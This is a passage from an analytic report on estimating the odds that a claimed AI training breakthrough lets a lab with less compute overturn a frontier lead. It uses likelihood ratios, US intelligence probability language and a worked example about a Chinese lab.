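The 36 innovations are those Barnett found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They are a suitable comparison for the size of a gain because developers had already adopted them in large models. The Transformer clearly gave more than a tenfold gain. Mixture-of-experts layers and the Chinchilla correction may also have done so at frontier scale, depending on whose estimate is right. The share of innovations with gains above tenfold is therefore between about 3% (one in 36) and 8% (three in 36).

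The value of 0.3 for the leader's response has the weakest support. It assumes that the follower tries to keep the method secret and that a lead of about six months would matter. If the follower publishes the method, 0.3 is far too high.

Using the bottom of every range gives 0.015%, and using the top gives 1.5%. This hundredfold spread exaggerates the uncertainty, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but 0.3% is still only a rough estimate.

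The chance that at least one claim succeeds is much higher. For fifty independent claims of the same quality, it is

1 − (1 − 0.003)⁵⁰ = 14%

An analyst can thus dismiss nearly every individual announcement and still take seriously the possibility that one of them will be right.

If a laboratory replicates the gain at frontier scale, the first chance rises from 0.2 to 1, and the claim's overall probability rises to 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5%. This assumes the replication reveals neither the size of the gain nor the method. If the leader ran the test, it already has the method, and the follower's chance of overtaking it this way is close to zero.

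When there are many claims, a smaller lead matters more than a successful replication. Suppose the chance that a gain exceeds the lead rises from 0.05 to 0.15 when the lead is threefold instead of tenfold, which is roughly what we would expect if gains twice as large are half as common. A single claim then has a 0.9% chance of overturning the lead, and fifty independent claims have a 36% chance that at least one does. However, the leader's secret methods may make the true lead larger than the ratio of chips.

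Claims often succeed or fail together, which changes the result for fifty claims but not for one.

| Fifty claims | Chance for one claim | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold lead, all independent | 0.3% | 14% |
| Tenfold lead, five ideas with ten versions each | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Tenfold lead, 10% chance that large gains are easy to find | 0.3% | 11% |
| Threefold lead, all independent | 0.9% | 36% |

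In the second row, all ten versions of an idea work or fail together, so fifty press releases count as five trials. This fits the recent record better than assuming full independence, because so many announcements are about the attention mechanism.

In the third row, there is a 10% chance that researchers are close to a much better kind of AI, in which case each claim has a 2.1% chance. Otherwise each has a 0.1% chance. The average is still 0.3%, but one success would raise the probability that researchers are close from 10% to 70%, and the next claim's chance to about 1.5%. An analyst who thinks that automated research will produce clusters of discoveries should use this kind of model.

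### Likelihood ratios and the value of evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The analyst converts the starting probability to odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance that a gain holds at frontier scale is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Evidence that is twice as likely if the gain holds as if it doesn't raises the odds to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. Evidence that is about equally likely either way should hardly change the estimate.

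The table ranks six common signs by how much they should raise the chance that a gain holds at frontier scale. The ratios are judgments based on how earlier claims turned out, and nobody has measured them.

| Sign | Assumed ratio | Chance after the sign, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A rich laboratory adopts the method in its main models | 15 | 79% |
| The gain stays steady or grows across several model sizes | 4 | 50% |
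| The comparison uses a well-tuned modern baseline | 3 | 43% |
| An outside group confirms the main results | 2 | 33% |
| The developer releases the model's weights | 1.4 | 26% |
| The developer publishes good benchmark scores | 1.2 | 23% |

A company's own benchmark scores rank last because nearly every company that announces a breakthrough has some. If a laboratory tries 20 useless designs and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) describes a similar worry about an AI forecasting test that developers can attempt many times. Companies also tune their models for well-known tests, which was one reason some forecasters in Epoch AI's survey expected high coding scores.

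Outsiders can use released weights to check what a model can do, but not how much compute the developer used or whether much of the model's ability came from distilling someone else's. An outside test is better evidence, but it can confirm a different claim from the one at issue. Appen's test of SubQ, for example, supported the claim of faster attention, but not of lower total training cost.

A gain measured against a tuned baseline deserves more weight, because weak baselines have produced many false gains, including for new optimizers. Results at several model sizes are even more informative, because they can show whether the gain shrinks as models grow. Three sizes are a reasonable minimum, since a straight line fits any two points.

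Adoption by a rich laboratory is the best evidence that a method works. But if that laboratory is the leader, adoption also means that the method will not overturn the lead, so the same evidence raises one of the three chances and eliminates another. An analyst should therefore apply each ratio only to the condition that the evidence concerns, then multiply the three chances again.

The most valuable evidence would be proof that the gain exceeds the lead. It could raise the overall estimate twentyfold, from 0.3% to 6%, because this is the least likely of the three conditions. Proof that the gain holds at frontier scale could raise the estimate at most fivefold, to 1.5%, and proof that the leader cannot adopt the method could raise it a little over threefold. If an analyst can ask a developer only one question, it should be how the method compares with the best one the leader uses now.

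A lack of published evidence should also change the estimate. Suppose developers publish results at several model sizes 60% of the time when a gain is real and 15% of the time when it isn't. Publication then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and silence has a ratio of 0.4/0.85, or 0.47. After a few months of silence, the chance that the gain holds should fall from 20% to about 11%. The analyst should first allow for the fact that some companies stay silent to protect a secret.

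Ratios can be multiplied only when the signs are independent. The six ratios in the table multiply to about 600, which would turn a 20% chance into more than 99%. That is far too confident because the signs are correlated. For example, a team careful enough to tune its baseline is also more likely to test several sizes.

### Probability language in US intelligence

American intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, set out in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive assigns a range to each expression of likelihood:

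| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The 0.3% chance for a single claim is below the bottom of the scale, so an analyst should give the number as well as a phrase. "Remote" would suggest at least 1%, more than three times the estimate. The 14% chance for fifty claims is "very unlikely", which some readers will take to mean they can ignore it.

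A writer in The Cipher Brief who has worked on thousands of assessments argues that analysts rarely use these percentages and that broader ranges would be more honest. This seems right for many political questions, where nobody can tell 50% from 55%. Broader ranges would be harmful for rare events, because the difference between 0.3% and 5% can determine whether a precaution is worth taking.

Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are, and is separate from likelihood. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a 0.3% estimate built from three rough inputs. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, since readers confuse the two. But it never defined the confidence levels, and according to the National Intelligence University, agencies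 have used them inconsistently. Analysts can address this by giving their reasons whenever they write "low confidence".

Under the directive, analysts should also consider alternative explanations, especially when an unlikely event would have large effects, and name indicators that would change their judgment. For an AI claim, the alternatives should include distillation, a larger training run than the developer admits, and benchmark questions that were in the model's training data.

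### Catching up and overtaking

An analyst should forecast catching up and overtaking separately. Public arguments about China have treated them as the same question. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* cited a Stanford report suggesting that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage, along with an estimate by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that the United States led by six to nine months. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead*, from a site run by investors, is more useful because it separates the two. It treats the gap as effectively closed and asks whether a Chinese model will reach first place on a major ranking and hold it.

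Under the lag formula, if effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a seven-month lag equals a 4.3-fold deficit in effective compute, and a three-month lag equals a 1.9-fold deficit. A Chinese laboratory could therefore cut its lag from seven months to three with a private gain of about 2.3-fold. If a gain has a 20% chance of holding at frontier scale, and then about a 20% chance of being at least 2.3-fold, one claim has a 4% chance of cutting the lag that much, which is more than ten times the chance of overturning a tenfold lead. The laboratory also only needs to keep the method private until it releases its next model.

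Each forecast needs a date, a measure and a minimum duration, as in "A Chinese model holds first place on Epoch AI's index for six months in a row before the end of 2028." "China catches up in AI" can't be scored because it has none of these. Even the specific version has a limit, since an index of public models doesn't cover models that leading developers keep internal.

Organizations that forecast for governments already break down large questions this way. CSET's *Future Indices* links crowd forecasts of measurable trends to broader scenarios for US–China relations, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative works with US government officials on questions about which countries will lead in AI. A ministry could add a few questions about compute leads to such a project at little cost and compare the resulting forecasts with its own.

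### False alarms, surprise and cheap hedges

Kott and Perconti warn that a country that fails to anticipate a critical military technology may suffer a "catastrophic surprise". False alarms also do harm. A government that relaxed its chip controls because a startup seemed to have made them irrelevant would give up a lead it still had. Analysts who raise the alarm over every press release will be ignored when a claim is real.

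Even a good screening test produces mostly false alarms when true cases are rare. If 1,000 claims each have a 0.3% chance of overturning a lead, about three will. A test that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag about 53 claims, about 50 of them wrongly. An alarm is therefore a reason to examine the claim more closely, but not to change policy.

The value of preparing for a rare event depends on its probability, the loss it would cause and how much of that loss preparation would prevent. Suppose an overturned lead would cost a country $1 billion, and preparation would prevent a fifth of the loss. Preparing for a single claim with a 0.3% chance of overturning the lead is then worth up to $600,000. Preparing for fifty independent claims, each with the same chance, is worth up to $28 million. These figures are invented, and a real loss could be far larger. A government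 should therefore budget for the whole stream of claims instead of starting a new program each time one makes the news.

The best hedges are useful even if no lead is ever overturned. A government can pay a trusted laboratory to reproduce promising methods at three model sizes. Renting a thousand chips for four days costs about $200,000 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. The government can also keep a set of private test questions, so that a new model's scores are informative on the day of its release. It can arrange in advance for a leading company to try a method at large scale, which would shorten the time a follower could stay ahead. Buying chips that run many kinds of model protects against a change of method that would make hardware built for one architecture obsolete.

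### An example judgment

Suppose a Chinese lab with a tenth of the leading American company's compute claims a twentyfold gain from a new training method. It releases the model's weights but keeps the method secret. An outside group confirms the test scores. The lab has not published results for more than one model size, and it measures the gain against a design from 2023.

The outside test has a ratio of 2 and the missing results have a ratio of 0.47, so they roughly cancel and the chance that the gain holds stays near 0.2. The twentyfold figure deserves little weight because it compares the new method with a 2023 design. If methods improve threefold a year, that design is about 27 times less efficient than the best current one, so the new method may have no advantage over what the leader already uses. The chance that the gain exceeds the lead therefore stays at 0.05. The chance that the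 leader cannot adopt the method in time stays at 0.3 because the method is secret.

For catching up, the method alone has a 4% chance of bringing the laboratory within three months of the frontier. Distillation or an unusually large training run might also achieve that. Allowing about 10% for these other routes, which is a guess, brings the total to roughly 15%. An analyst could then write:

> The new training method has about a 0.3% chance of putting the laboratory ahead of every American company for at least six months before the end of 2028. The laboratory is very unlikely (about 15%) to come within three months of the public frontier in that period by any route. Confidence in both estimates is low because they rest on a few past cases and on rough assumptions about how often new methods work in very large models. Reasonable changes to those assumptions put the chance of overtaking anywhere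 between 0.015% and 1.5%. The estimates also assume that the American leader keeps a tenfold advantage in compute. An outside group has confirmed the model's scores, but distillation or undisclosed compute could explain them without any new method. If independent tests at three model sizes showed more than a tenfold gain over the best current method, the chance of overtaking would rise to about 7.5%. It would fall to nearly zero if the method were published or appeared in an American model.

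The 7.5% comes from raising the first two chances to 0.5 each and leaving the third at 0.3. Even then, the laboratory would probably not take the lead, but a government would have good reason to pay for a test at frontier scale.
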